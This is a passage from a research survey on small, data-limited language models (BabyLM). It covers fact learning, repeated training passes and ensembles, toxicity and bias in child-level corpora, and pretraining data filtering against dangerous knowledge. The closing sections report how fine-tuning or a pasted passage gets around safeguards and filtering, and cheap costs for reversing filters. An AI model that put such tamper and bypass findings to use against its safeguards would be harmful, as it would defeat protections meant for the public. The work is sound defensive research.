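The first term comes from facts and the second from grammar. *A* and *B* are constants, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when more of the facts are rare. If α is 0.5, training on 100 times as much text reduces the grammar term to a hundredth but the fact term only to a tenth. Pan and colleagues also predict that a model learns common facts before rare ones, and they confirmed this with artificial data.

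Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured how a fact's frequency in real text affects whether models learn it. They trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts, such as who manufactures an aircraft. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the sentences that named both things it connects, such as the aircraft and its manufacturer. The models were right about 79 to 89 percent of the time for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26 to 33 percent of the time for the rest.

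They also fitted a curve to the results. For a fact that appears *x* times, the probability of a correct answer is roughly

1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^α

Here α measures how efficiently a model learns facts, and is unrelated to the α in Pan and colleagues' formula. The best model had an α of 0.12. By this curve, it would answer correctly about 34 percent of the time after ten mentions of a fact, 49 percent after a hundred and 62 percent after a thousand. Halving the error rate takes about 300 times as many mentions.

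This is a problem for a small corpus. Five billion tokens of Wikipedia are roughly 3.5 billion words, so a fact mentioned 1,000 times there would appear about three times in a random sample of 10 million words. Ten passes through the sample would give the model about 30 exposures, but only to the same three sentences. Choosing text about a few subjects can help, because such a corpus repeats their facts more often, as TinyStories does.

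Frequency only partly determines which facts a model learns. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that it strongly predicts whether a model can recall a fact, in several languages. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. The number of different things to learn matters too. In experiments with invented biographies, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that a model first learned general patterns, such as which answers were common, and then stopped improving for a while before it learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of individuals.

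Lack of storage space is a less likely explanation. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2 models can store at least 2 bits of factual information per parameter if they see each fact 1,000 times during training. At that rate, Qiushi Engine's 36-million-parameter model would have room for about 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, but its corpus repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times.

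Everyday knowledge is also hard to learn from text because people seldom write it down. Zhang and colleagues point out that people learn most of it without language, so a text-only model should need much more text than a child hears. Text that spells out everyday events can supply some of what is missing, which may be why Feng and colleagues' models improved on EWoK with more synthetic conversations but not with more family conversations.

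Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a model may represent a feature of language without using it to solve a task. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), RoBERTa learned to represent grammatical features from fairly little text, but needed more than a billion words before it began to rely on them over surface features. ELC-BERT's score on MSGS suggests that this threshold depends heavily on how a model is trained. The thresholds for SuperGLUE may also be flexible. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments with T5, another model design, in which models trained repeatedly on about 500 million words did about as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion.

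### Why combining facts is harder still

A model answering a question that depends on two facts needs to recall both. If it has a one-in-three chance of recalling each, independently, it will recall both only one time in nine. It must also be able to combine them, which is a separate skill.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used text about invented people to test whether models can combine facts. A model might correctly answer that Ada's closest friend is Ben, and give Ben's birth date, but fail on "When was Ada's closest friend born?" These failures persisted even when the model recalled 97 percent of the single facts. Adding combined facts to the pretraining text helped the model answer new questions about the people in those facts, but never about people who appeared only in single facts.

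These models had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. Large models often avoid the problem by first writing "Ada's closest friend is Ben". BabyLM's tests compare the probabilities of finished answers, so models can't write out the step and must do the harder kind of reasoning.

Without such help, a model can need an enormous amount of text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series on storage, reports that models with 8 billion parameters began to answer the simplest two-step questions only after training on a trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many as a 10-million-word BabyLM corpus contains. That figure is for ordinary training text, though. The paper recommends mixing in examples of reasoning from early in pretraining, because a short stage of later training may not be enough to add the skill.

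A child-scale corpus has little room for worked examples, since each one takes the place of other text. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) examined this trade-off with questions that require following two, three or four relationships between people. Models trained on a mixture of plain facts and worked examples did better on unfamiliar combinations than models trained on either alone. Four-step questions needed a larger share of plain facts in the mixture.

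## More computation on the same words

A BabyLM model may score badly because its corpus contains too little to learn from, or because the model didn't learn enough of what is there. If the second reason matters, researchers can use more computation to improve the model without adding text. They can make more passes over the corpus, use a larger network, or train several networks and combine them.

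### What the BabyLM rounds show

The early winners used a great deal of computation. Trhlik and colleagues report that LTG-BERT, the design behind the 2023 winner, made 1,500 passes through the 100-million-word corpus. That took roughly as much processor time as training the original BERT, which needs more than 500 hours on a current graphics processor. Warstadt and colleagues report more than 450 passes for the winner itself, ELC-BERT. The reason for such a large difference is unclear, since ELC-BERT used training settings taken from LTG-BERT (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023, *Not all layers are equally as important*). The two models also scored within about half a point of each other on BLiMP, the grammar test, and on GLUE.

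*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reported that in 2024, models trained with more computation tended to score higher. In 2025, after the organisers had limited training to ten passes over the text, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. The limit probably weakened the relationship, since entrants could no longer use computation for hundreds of passes. The computation figures were also poor. Entrants supplied their own, and the organisers' plot for the 10-million-word track extends down to around 100,000 arithmetic operations, too few for a model to process a single word.

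GPT-BERT gives a better idea of how much the cap lowers scores. Before the cap, it scored 81 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, whereas an official ten-pass version scored 71.66. The 2024 team had also adjusted its training text, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. The best ten-pass model trained on 100 million words had reached 80.75 by May 2026, so many passes through 10 million words seem to teach about as much grammar as ten passes through 100 million. The same isn't true of everyday knowledge, since a ten-pass model has beaten the best EWoK score from 2024, when entrants could repeat their text without limit.

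### Why repeated text loses value

Researchers usually measure these effects with a model's loss, which is the average surprisal of the correct token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 5 percent. Early in training, loss falls on both the training text and unseen text. After enough repetition, the model begins to memorise passages and overfits, which means its loss on unseen text rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling. Trhlik and colleagues described LTG-BERT as overfitted and found that its scores improved when they deleted some gender information from its internal vectors.

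Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses value. They fitted a rule that converts a repeated corpus into an equivalent amount of new text. If *U* is the number of tokens in the corpus and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, the equivalent amount is about

*U* + 15*U*(1 − e^(−*R*/15))

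The fourth pass raises *R* from 2 to 3, so it is worth 15(e^(−2/15) − e^(−3/15)), or about 0.85 of the first pass. The fortieth is worth about 0.08. For a 100-million-word corpus, the rule gives these values in millions of new words:

| Pass | Value of that pass | Value of all passes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 97 | 197 |
| 4th | 85 | 372 |
| 10th | 57 | 777 |
| 40th | 8 | 1,489 |
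| 450th | Almost 0 | 1,600 |

Going from ten passes to 450 would therefore roughly double the effective amount of text, and further passes would add nothing.

The rule is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues found that loss rose partway through some runs, including runs with 44 passes, and that their rule underestimated the final loss. In their experiment with 100 million tokens, roughly 20 to 60 passes gave the best results.

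Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on different amounts of new text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of new text after about

2.7 × *T*^0.24

passes, where *T* is the number of tokens processed per parameter, counting repeats. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small trained on 100 million words, that works out at roughly four passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. Larger models also overfitted sooner. On a corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

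Chai and Xiong also got much worse results when they trained on one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next, even though the total number of repeats was the same. BabyLM's teacher-correction baseline was trained this way, with seven passes through each set of corrected passages, which may be one reason it scored lower than plain GPT-2 on the language tests. Chai and Xiong found that the benefit of repetition shrank faster for more predictable text. They did not test speech to children, but it is so repetitive that it may be a particularly poor choice for heavy repetition.

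### Better use of 200 million tokens

Chai and Xiong kept their training recipe fixed, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best recipe when text is scarce and computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, perhaps 100 to 150 million words.

With ordinary training, a 300-million-parameter model improved over the first several passes and then overfitted. Larger models helped little. Using about ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

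Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that recurs throughout the text keeps restoring the relevant parameters, but a detail from one passage seldom does, so the model memorises less. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best settings ranged from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew. The models still did best with only 8 or 16 passes, so BabyLM's cap may limit a single next-word model fairly little.

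Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, starting from different random values, and averaged their predictions. The models in such an ensemble make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe | Best loss | Text that ordinary training would need |
|---|---|---|
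| Ordinary training, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| The same, with an unlimited number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Kim and colleagues calculated the last column by running ordinary training on up to 1.6 billion tokens and working out how many tokens it would need to reach each loss. The last two rows are extrapolations to models or ensembles of unlimited size. Among the models they actually trained, the best single one matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched it on 3.75 times as much.

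Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every model in it has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, and trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained only on the original text, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even when the new text came from just one model of the same size, the student outperformed its teacher. This is surprising, since the teacher had learned from the same 200 million tokens of original text. One theory is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, much as an ensemble would.

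The lower loss also improved test scores. The best ensemble scored about 9 percent higher on average than the best ordinary model on two science tests and PIQA, which tests everyday physical tasks.

### The Slowrun contest

The research group Q Labs runs a public contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

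Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the gain to 12.9 times by making ensembles cheaper to train:

1. They lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, over two passes and save a copy of the model. They then raise the rate again, so that the next copy turns out somewhat different.
2. After a warm-up, each new copy learns from both the text and the predictions of the copy before it.
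3. They average the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that improve the combined prediction on unseen text.

All the models below have 1.8 billion parameters and learned from the same 100 million tokens.

| Total passes | Method | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | 3.802 |
| 4 | One model | 3.365 |
| 256 | Eight separate models, averaged | 3.048 |
| 256 | q0 | 3.003 |
| 960 | q0 | 2.987 |

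Going from one pass to four lowered the loss by 0.44, and going from four to 256 with q0 lowered it by another 0.36. The next 704 passes lowered it by less than 0.02, so this method also seems close to its limit.

The test scores are high for so little text. The 960-pass version scored 67.7 percent on PIQA and 49.5 percent on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Velasco and Roque's 256-million-parameter model scored 61.0 and 42.1 percent after training on 20 times as much web text. The two groups may have scored the tests slightly differently, and the q0 models are far larger. Still, the comparison suggests that many small models score badly partly because of their size and training, not only because they lack text.

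By a rough calculation, training the 960-pass version took more than a thousand times as much computation as training BabyLM's ten-pass GPT-2 baseline. Running these models also takes a lot of computation. The 256-pass version worked best with all 128 of its copies, although 16 did nearly as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the copies into one model but did not try it.

### Diffusion language models

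Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the task on each pass. Diffusion language models, such as BabyLM's Simple Diffusion, train with a different random share of each passage hidden every time. In other 2025 experiments, diffusion models beat ordinary next-word models when both trained repeatedly on a small corpus.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, attribute most of that advantage to weak regularisation, meaning too little protection against overfitting, in the ordinary models. They trained both types, with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens:

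| Weight decay | Next-word model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the models' true loss, so the two types are roughly level when weight decay is strong.

Hiding words still helps a little. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both intact passages and copies with some words hidden, the loss of their largest model (1.4 billion parameters) fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. A similar effect may explain why LTG-BERT did well even after hundreds of passes over its text, since its training also hides different words each time.

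### What a tenfold gain would mean

If these gains applied to a 100-million-word corpus, a fivefold gain would make it worth 500 million words under ordinary training, and a tenfold gain a billion. Llama 3's 77,000-fold advantage in training words would still be about 15,000-fold after a fivefold gain and 7,700-fold after a tenfold gain. Developers of large models could also use these methods. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict similar gains for larger corpora, although hundreds of passes through trillions of words would be extremely expensive.

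A tenfold gain could still matter for some abilities. But it would only make a 100-million-word corpus as useful as one of a billion words, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores for common sense and most SuperGLUE tasks rose fastest beyond that size.

Models with equal loss can also differ in what they know. A billion words contain many facts that a 100-million-word sample leaves out, and no amount of computation can recover a fact that is neither in the text nor implied by it. Xu and colleagues found that many of the tokens where hiding words helped most were common words, such as "and" or "of", that were hard to predict because of unusual text just before them. But Mandal and colleagues estimate that their 960-pass version did as well on ARC-Easy as an ordinary model trained on about 13 times as much text, so the gains extend to some questions about the world.

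All of these gains come from web text, which is similar to a child's input in quantity but not in content. Web pages explain science, history and household repairs, while the BabyLM corpus consists largely of family talk, film dialogue and children's stories. The closest equivalent on BabyLM text is Vaira and colleagues' distilled model, which did no better than guessing on EWoK after training on 10 million words. Nobody appears to have published a test of large ensembles with strong weight decay on the full 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. Such a test would show much more clearly whether child-level text contains everyday knowledge that ordinary training misses.

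## Harmful content in child-level corpora

The hope that child-level models will be safer depends partly on the assumption that text at a child's language level is also suitable for children. Trhlik and colleagues checked this for the 2023 BabyLM corpus and found that the corpus was more toxic than a much larger one written mostly for adults. They wanted a substitute for BERT in bias research that takes less compute to train, so they needed to know whether BabyLM text could teach a model the same prejudices.

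### Toxic sentences in the 2023 corpus

BERT's original training text is unavailable, so Trhlik and colleagues rebuilt it from Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion tokens in all. They then ran two existing classifiers on the sentences in both corpora. One, Detoxify, detects toxic language in general, and the other was designed to find hate speech on social media.

| | BabyLM corpus | BERT reconstruction |
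|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 3.12% | 0.95% |
| Hateful sentences | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| Average sentence length | 15.9 words | 19.8 words |
| Reading level (American school grade) | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The BabyLM corpus is easier to read than the BERT reconstruction, but a higher proportion of its sentences are toxic. Because its sentences are shorter, the gap is wider per word, with about 2 toxic sentences per 1,000 words against 0.5 in the BERT reconstruction. The BabyLM corpus is so much smaller that it still contains far fewer toxic sentences in total, roughly 190,000 by these figures, compared with about 1.4 million.

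Trhlik and colleagues worried that their classifiers were too sensitive for such simple text, so they read 200 of the BabyLM sentences the classifiers had flagged. They judged the vast majority to be toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language. Of the three printed examples, one contains a racial slur and another is sexually obscene. The third only mentions people who don't want to look like "morons", which many parents would tolerate.

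This check gives little evidence of what the classifiers missed. A classifier that looks for abusive wording may miss a violent scene or a stereotype if the wording is polite. The two classifiers also disagreed a good deal. Together they flagged 3.39 percent of the BabyLM sentences, which means that Detoxify passed about half of the sentences that the other classifier flagged as hateful. Because the hand check covered only BabyLM text, the threefold difference between the corpora is less certain than the finding that the BabyLM corpus contains a lot of abuse.

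### Where the abuse probably came from

Film subtitles and conversations between adults are likely sources of the toxic sentences, though Trhlik and colleagues didn't break them down by source. Characters in films threaten and insult each other, and adults swear when they talk. Subtitles made up nearly a third of the corpus, while speech to children was only a small part. The BERT reconstruction has no transcribed speech except what its articles and books quote, and Wikipedia's editors remove abuse.

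Old books are another possible source of harmful content. Most of Project Gutenberg's books are old enough to be out of copyright, and some children's stories from that period contain racial caricatures that few publishers would print today. Later versions of the corpus have fewer film subtitles and much more speech to children, which may have lowered the toxicity rate, but they also include more children's stories from Project Gutenberg.

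Despite this, the corpus may still be a reasonable imitation of childhood. The BabyLM Challenge website (2026) describes it as "developmentally plausible", meaning roughly that a child could have encountered this kind of language. Children overhear arguments and watch films meant for older viewers. A psychologist might therefore want to keep some of the swearing that a developer of a children's chatbot would want to remove.

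### Measuring bias with stereotype pairs

A model can absorb prejudices from its training text without ever writing a slur. Trhlik and colleagues measured this with two tests that work much like the minimal pairs used for grammar, except that both sentences are grammatical:

- **CrowS-Pairs** uses pairs of whole sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. A pair might be "The women couldn't read the map" and "The men couldn't read the map".
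- **StereoSet** offers a choice of words to complete a sentence. For "The lawyer was very ...", the options might be "greedy", which fits a stereotype, "generous", which goes against it, and "triangular", which makes no sense.

The bias score is the percentage of items in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version than to the opposite one. A model that did so in 60 out of 100 items would score 60, and a model with no overall tendency either way would score 50.

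However, a model that had learned nothing would also score about 50. It can't prefer the stereotype about lawyers if it has never learned what "greedy" means. A score near 50 is therefore a good sign only if the model is competent in other ways. Trhlik and colleagues note that some BabyLM models had learned too few words to show much bias.

The study compared bias with competence in nine BabyLM models and sixteen standard ones, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Each model's bias was the average of its two bias scores, and its competence was the average of its scores on BLiMP, the BLiMP supplement and EWoK, which test grammar, dialogue and everyday knowledge. More competent models were more biased in both groups, with a correlation of 0.83 among the BabyLM models and 0.75 among the standard ones. With so few models, the difference between the two correlations isn't meaningful, but both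 are strong.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that small models will be harmless. The tests themselves probably produce some of the relationship, since a model needs some command of language before it can show a preference. But part of it may also come from how these models learn. They learn which words occur together, so a model that learns to associate "doctor" with "hospital" will also associate "doctor" with "he" if the text pairs them often enough. In the 2023 corpus, male terms made up 2.07 percent of the words and female terms 1.03 percent, a more lopsided ratio than in the BERT reconstruction.

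Preferring one sentence to another is also very different from treating people unfairly. Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores based on such preferences were only weakly related to bias in practical tasks. They couldn't run more advanced tests of that kind because BabyLM models don't understand enough.

### Changing the text before training

A small corpus makes it practical to change the text, train a new model and observe the effect. One of the organisers' designs from 2024, based on LTG-BERT, takes 30 to 40 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Trhlik and colleagues trained the LTG-BERT-based design on several altered versions of the 2023 corpus, each for the same number of steps.

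The first experiment balanced the genders in the corpus by adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word. For example, "He fixed his bike" would be added to match "She fixed her bike". This made the corpus about 59 percent larger. The model learned some of the grammar and everyday knowledge more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and ended up clearly less biased. A control experiment instead added the same number of exact copies of random sentences. That slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from the balancing. Training with four different random seeds gave similar results.

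They then tried two ways of removing the toxic and hateful sentences:

1. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote them in inoffensive language. The new model's language scores rose slightly, but its bias fell surprisingly little.
2. They deleted the sentences altogether. Bias fell substantially, and the language scores dropped a little.

Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the language scores by about as much as deleting the toxic ones, but didn't reduce bias as much. Bias therefore seems to have fallen because the toxic sentences were gone, not because the corpus was smaller. The effect is large for removing about 3 percent of the sentences. Repeat runs would make it more convincing, but Trhlik and colleagues report them for gender balancing and not for toxicity.

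The researchers suggest that the rewriting worked poorly because it brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. Another explanation may be that they asked Llama to make each sentence inoffensive "without changing its meaning". A sentence that calls a group stupid still means that when it is worded politely. If so, rewriting removes the rudeness but keeps the prejudice, and a toxicity classifier would label the corpus clean.

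The method that worked best used a purpose-built language model to change the gender or race of people mentioned in the corpus, one 128-token passage at a time. In one transcript of a parent talking about a ladybird costume, "Catherine" became "Cameron" and "she" became "he". The model altered 85 percent of the passages, nearly always by changing gender. Bias fell further than with gender balancing, and the language scores rose slightly. An earlier study found much the same with RoBERTa, at about 800 times the cost.

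These experiments are worth taking seriously mainly because their results agree with those from larger models. Trhlik and colleagues also applied several existing bias-reduction methods to already trained models, and the BabyLM model, which is cheap to train, usually changed in the same direction as BERT. They recommend using BabyLM models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models. BabyLM models are already useful for this, although the work relies on their faults as much as their abilities.

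However, deleting toxic text may not be best for every model. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that researchers trained Olmo-1B on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Including a limited amount of 4chan text made the model easier to detoxify afterwards, apparently because it had formed a sharper internal representation of toxic language. This helps only if the developer then detoxifies the model. Most BabyLM models are not detoxified, so for them it is probably safer to leave the abuse out.

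### Toxic replies and the 2026 corpus

The BabyLM organisers had a practical reason to care about harmful content. Gul and colleagues write that models trained on the official 100-million-word corpus can produce toxic text and hate speech, which made it hard to sustain long conversations between a BabyLM model and its teacher. They attribute this finding to ContingentChat, the 2025 attempt to teach such a model to converse. Salhan and colleagues, who built ContingentChat, print several strange replies but no toxic ones. They don't count toxic replies, so we can't tell from their paper how common they were.

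Even a low rate of toxic sentences would matter in conversation. If a model wrote them at random, as often as they occur in the 2023 corpus, a conversation in which it wrote 20 sentences would have a 47 percent chance of containing at least one. Real abuse tends to cluster, which would lower the figure, but a chatbot for children would be unusable if it failed in even one conversation out of ten.

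For 2026, the organisers released detoxified versions of the 100-million-word corpus, the 10-million-word corpus and the collection that includes images. Gul and colleagues write that they followed the procedure of Trhlik and colleagues, but their description of the dataset does not make clear whether they rewrote or deleted the toxic sentences. This matters because the two methods affected bias very differently. The mixture of sources is much the same as in 2025 and still includes film subtitles and adult conversation.

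Models can still learn grammar from the cleaned text. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, a distilled model with 58 million parameters scored 70.2 percent on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after training on 10 million words of it. But this result doesn't compare training on the text before and after cleaning, and it doesn't show whether models trained on the new corpus are less toxic or biased.

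*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the competition's official tasks for the two English tracks, which cover grammar, knowledge, object tracking, language understanding and similarity to people. None of them measures toxicity or stereotypes, so an entry could win while still producing hate speech. Entrants may also replace the cleaned corpus with their own text, so the competition won't settle whether cleaning helps. The most direct evidence that it does is still the deletion experiment on the 2023 corpus, which measured the model's preferences between sentences, not what it wrote.

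### Violence in stories for three-year-olds

Finke and colleagues found graphic descriptions of violence in TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words for three- and four-year-olds. They don't estimate how many stories were affected. Synthetic stories should be easier to keep clean, because a developer can specify what goes into them, but the prompts for TinyStories may have contributed to the problem. Each prompt required three random words, and some also required a bad ending. A simple vocabulary doesn't rule out violence either, since "knife", "blood" and "dead" are short, common words.

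Finke and colleagues found no violent stories in SimpleStories, their replacement. They credit the better safety training of newer language models such as GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the stories. That is plausible, particularly because some of their requests seemed likely to produce violent stories. The list of themes includes revenge and betrayal, and a third of the requests named a type of author, which could be "someone evil", "a cruel person" or "a hurt, ill-intentioned person". If every type was equally likely, the requests for more than 80,000 of the 2 million English stories named one of those three.

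But Finke and colleagues don't describe how they looked for violence, and they can't have read all 450 million words. They also changed both the requests and the model, so the improvement may not be due to safety training alone.

Even without violence, the stories are not entirely innocent. Finke and colleagues deliberately included themes such as betrayal and long-term thinking so that researchers could study how models represent them. Each story is labeled with its requested theme and topic, so a developer who didn't want a model to learn about deception could try to remove stories by label, but the labels would be a rough guide at best. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to infer the labels of 200 stories from their text, it got 49 percent of the topics right but only 22.5 percent of the themes. A story can have several themes, so many stories with other labels probably involve deception too.

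### Checking a corpus by hand

A small corpus has an advantage here because people can inspect it. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute could finish 10 million words in about four months, and 100 million in a little over three years. Ten people could read the 100 million words in about four months. Llama 3's training text would take one reader hundreds of thousands of years.

Running a classifier first would make most of that reading unnecessary. The two classifiers flagged about 210,000 sentences in the 2023 corpus, which one person could check in about seven weeks at five seconds each. Someone could then read a random sample of the remaining sentences to estimate how much the classifiers had missed.

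A label such as "child-appropriate" can't replace this work. In the BabyLM corpus, the label referred to the language level and intended audience of some sources, and in TinyStories it referred to what the developers had asked for. Neither corpus was clean. Someone also has to decide what "clean" means, and careful readers will disagree about a film character who says "moron", an old adventure story with a racial caricature, or a fairy tale in which a wolf eats a grandmother.

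## Comparison with large models trained on filtered data

A developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge can start from a small corpus or use data filtering, which removes only the dangerous parts of a large corpus before pretraining. Developers have to use software to filter the text, because people can't read hundreds of billions of words.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each request and answer, but people who download a model can switch off such checks and train it further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo the methods that make a finished model refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous material. They tested whether a model that never learned this material is harder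 to misuse.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

The target was biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of scientific papers and test questions on related but mostly harmless topics. Their filter had two stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B listed key terms from the 24,453 documents in that collection. The filter searched every document in the training text for these terms, and kept the roughly 92 percent that contained fewer than two.
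2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the rest by their meaning. An article that mentioned pathogens in a harmless context could therefore stay.

The first stage only matches words, so it takes very little computation. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final part. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part, where it removed only 5 percent of documents. Assuming two tokens per word, the larger BabyLM corpus is less than 0.04 percent of the size of this training text.

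The biology test has four options per question, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on this version, though not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a trained model processes harmful text. In the second, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no clear effect on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading.

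Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to give a model an ability that it lost or never learned. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens about the removed subject, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not affect the filtered models.

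The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so a user could get around the filter by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking prevented this, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could read the passage themselves, so the model might add little. This argument is less reassuring when the model is more capable, because it could explain the passage and help apply it.

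### Removing single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise safe article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove the model's medical knowledge without damaging its knowledge of biology. In an article about growing vegetables indoors, their filter might mark a phrase about salmonella and leave the rest.

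They treated the marked tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's context, but the model is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model is never exposed to it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, it would need about 30 times less with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token removal. The second figure looks like an extrapolation, because their smallest model probably used only about 900 times less computation than their largest, if computation rose with the square of model size, as it usually does in this kind of training. Still, the figure implies that the largest model trained with token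 removal predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters. The larger model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its scores in non-medical subjects hardly changed.

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but this trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and their best classifier still mislabelled about 11 percent of tokens. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether a dangerous ability can emerge from text that a filter would correctly classify as harmless.

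### The cost of restoring what a filter removed

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that either included or excluded proteins from viruses.

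Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

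However, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost less than 80 dollars in computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text.

Filtering is a much stronger safeguard when the dangerous text is scarce than when anyone can download it. Most viral protein sequences are public, but text that teaches someone to make a weapon should be harder to find, and writing it takes expertise. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the research collection they drew on, including its test questions.

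Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), in *DETER*, made tampering harder still. They pretrained models on text with medicine filtered out, alternating this with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker would need more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to undo this training as to undo filtering alone. The trade-off between resistance to tampering and damage to other abilities improved as models grew.

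### When cleaner text makes a model less safe

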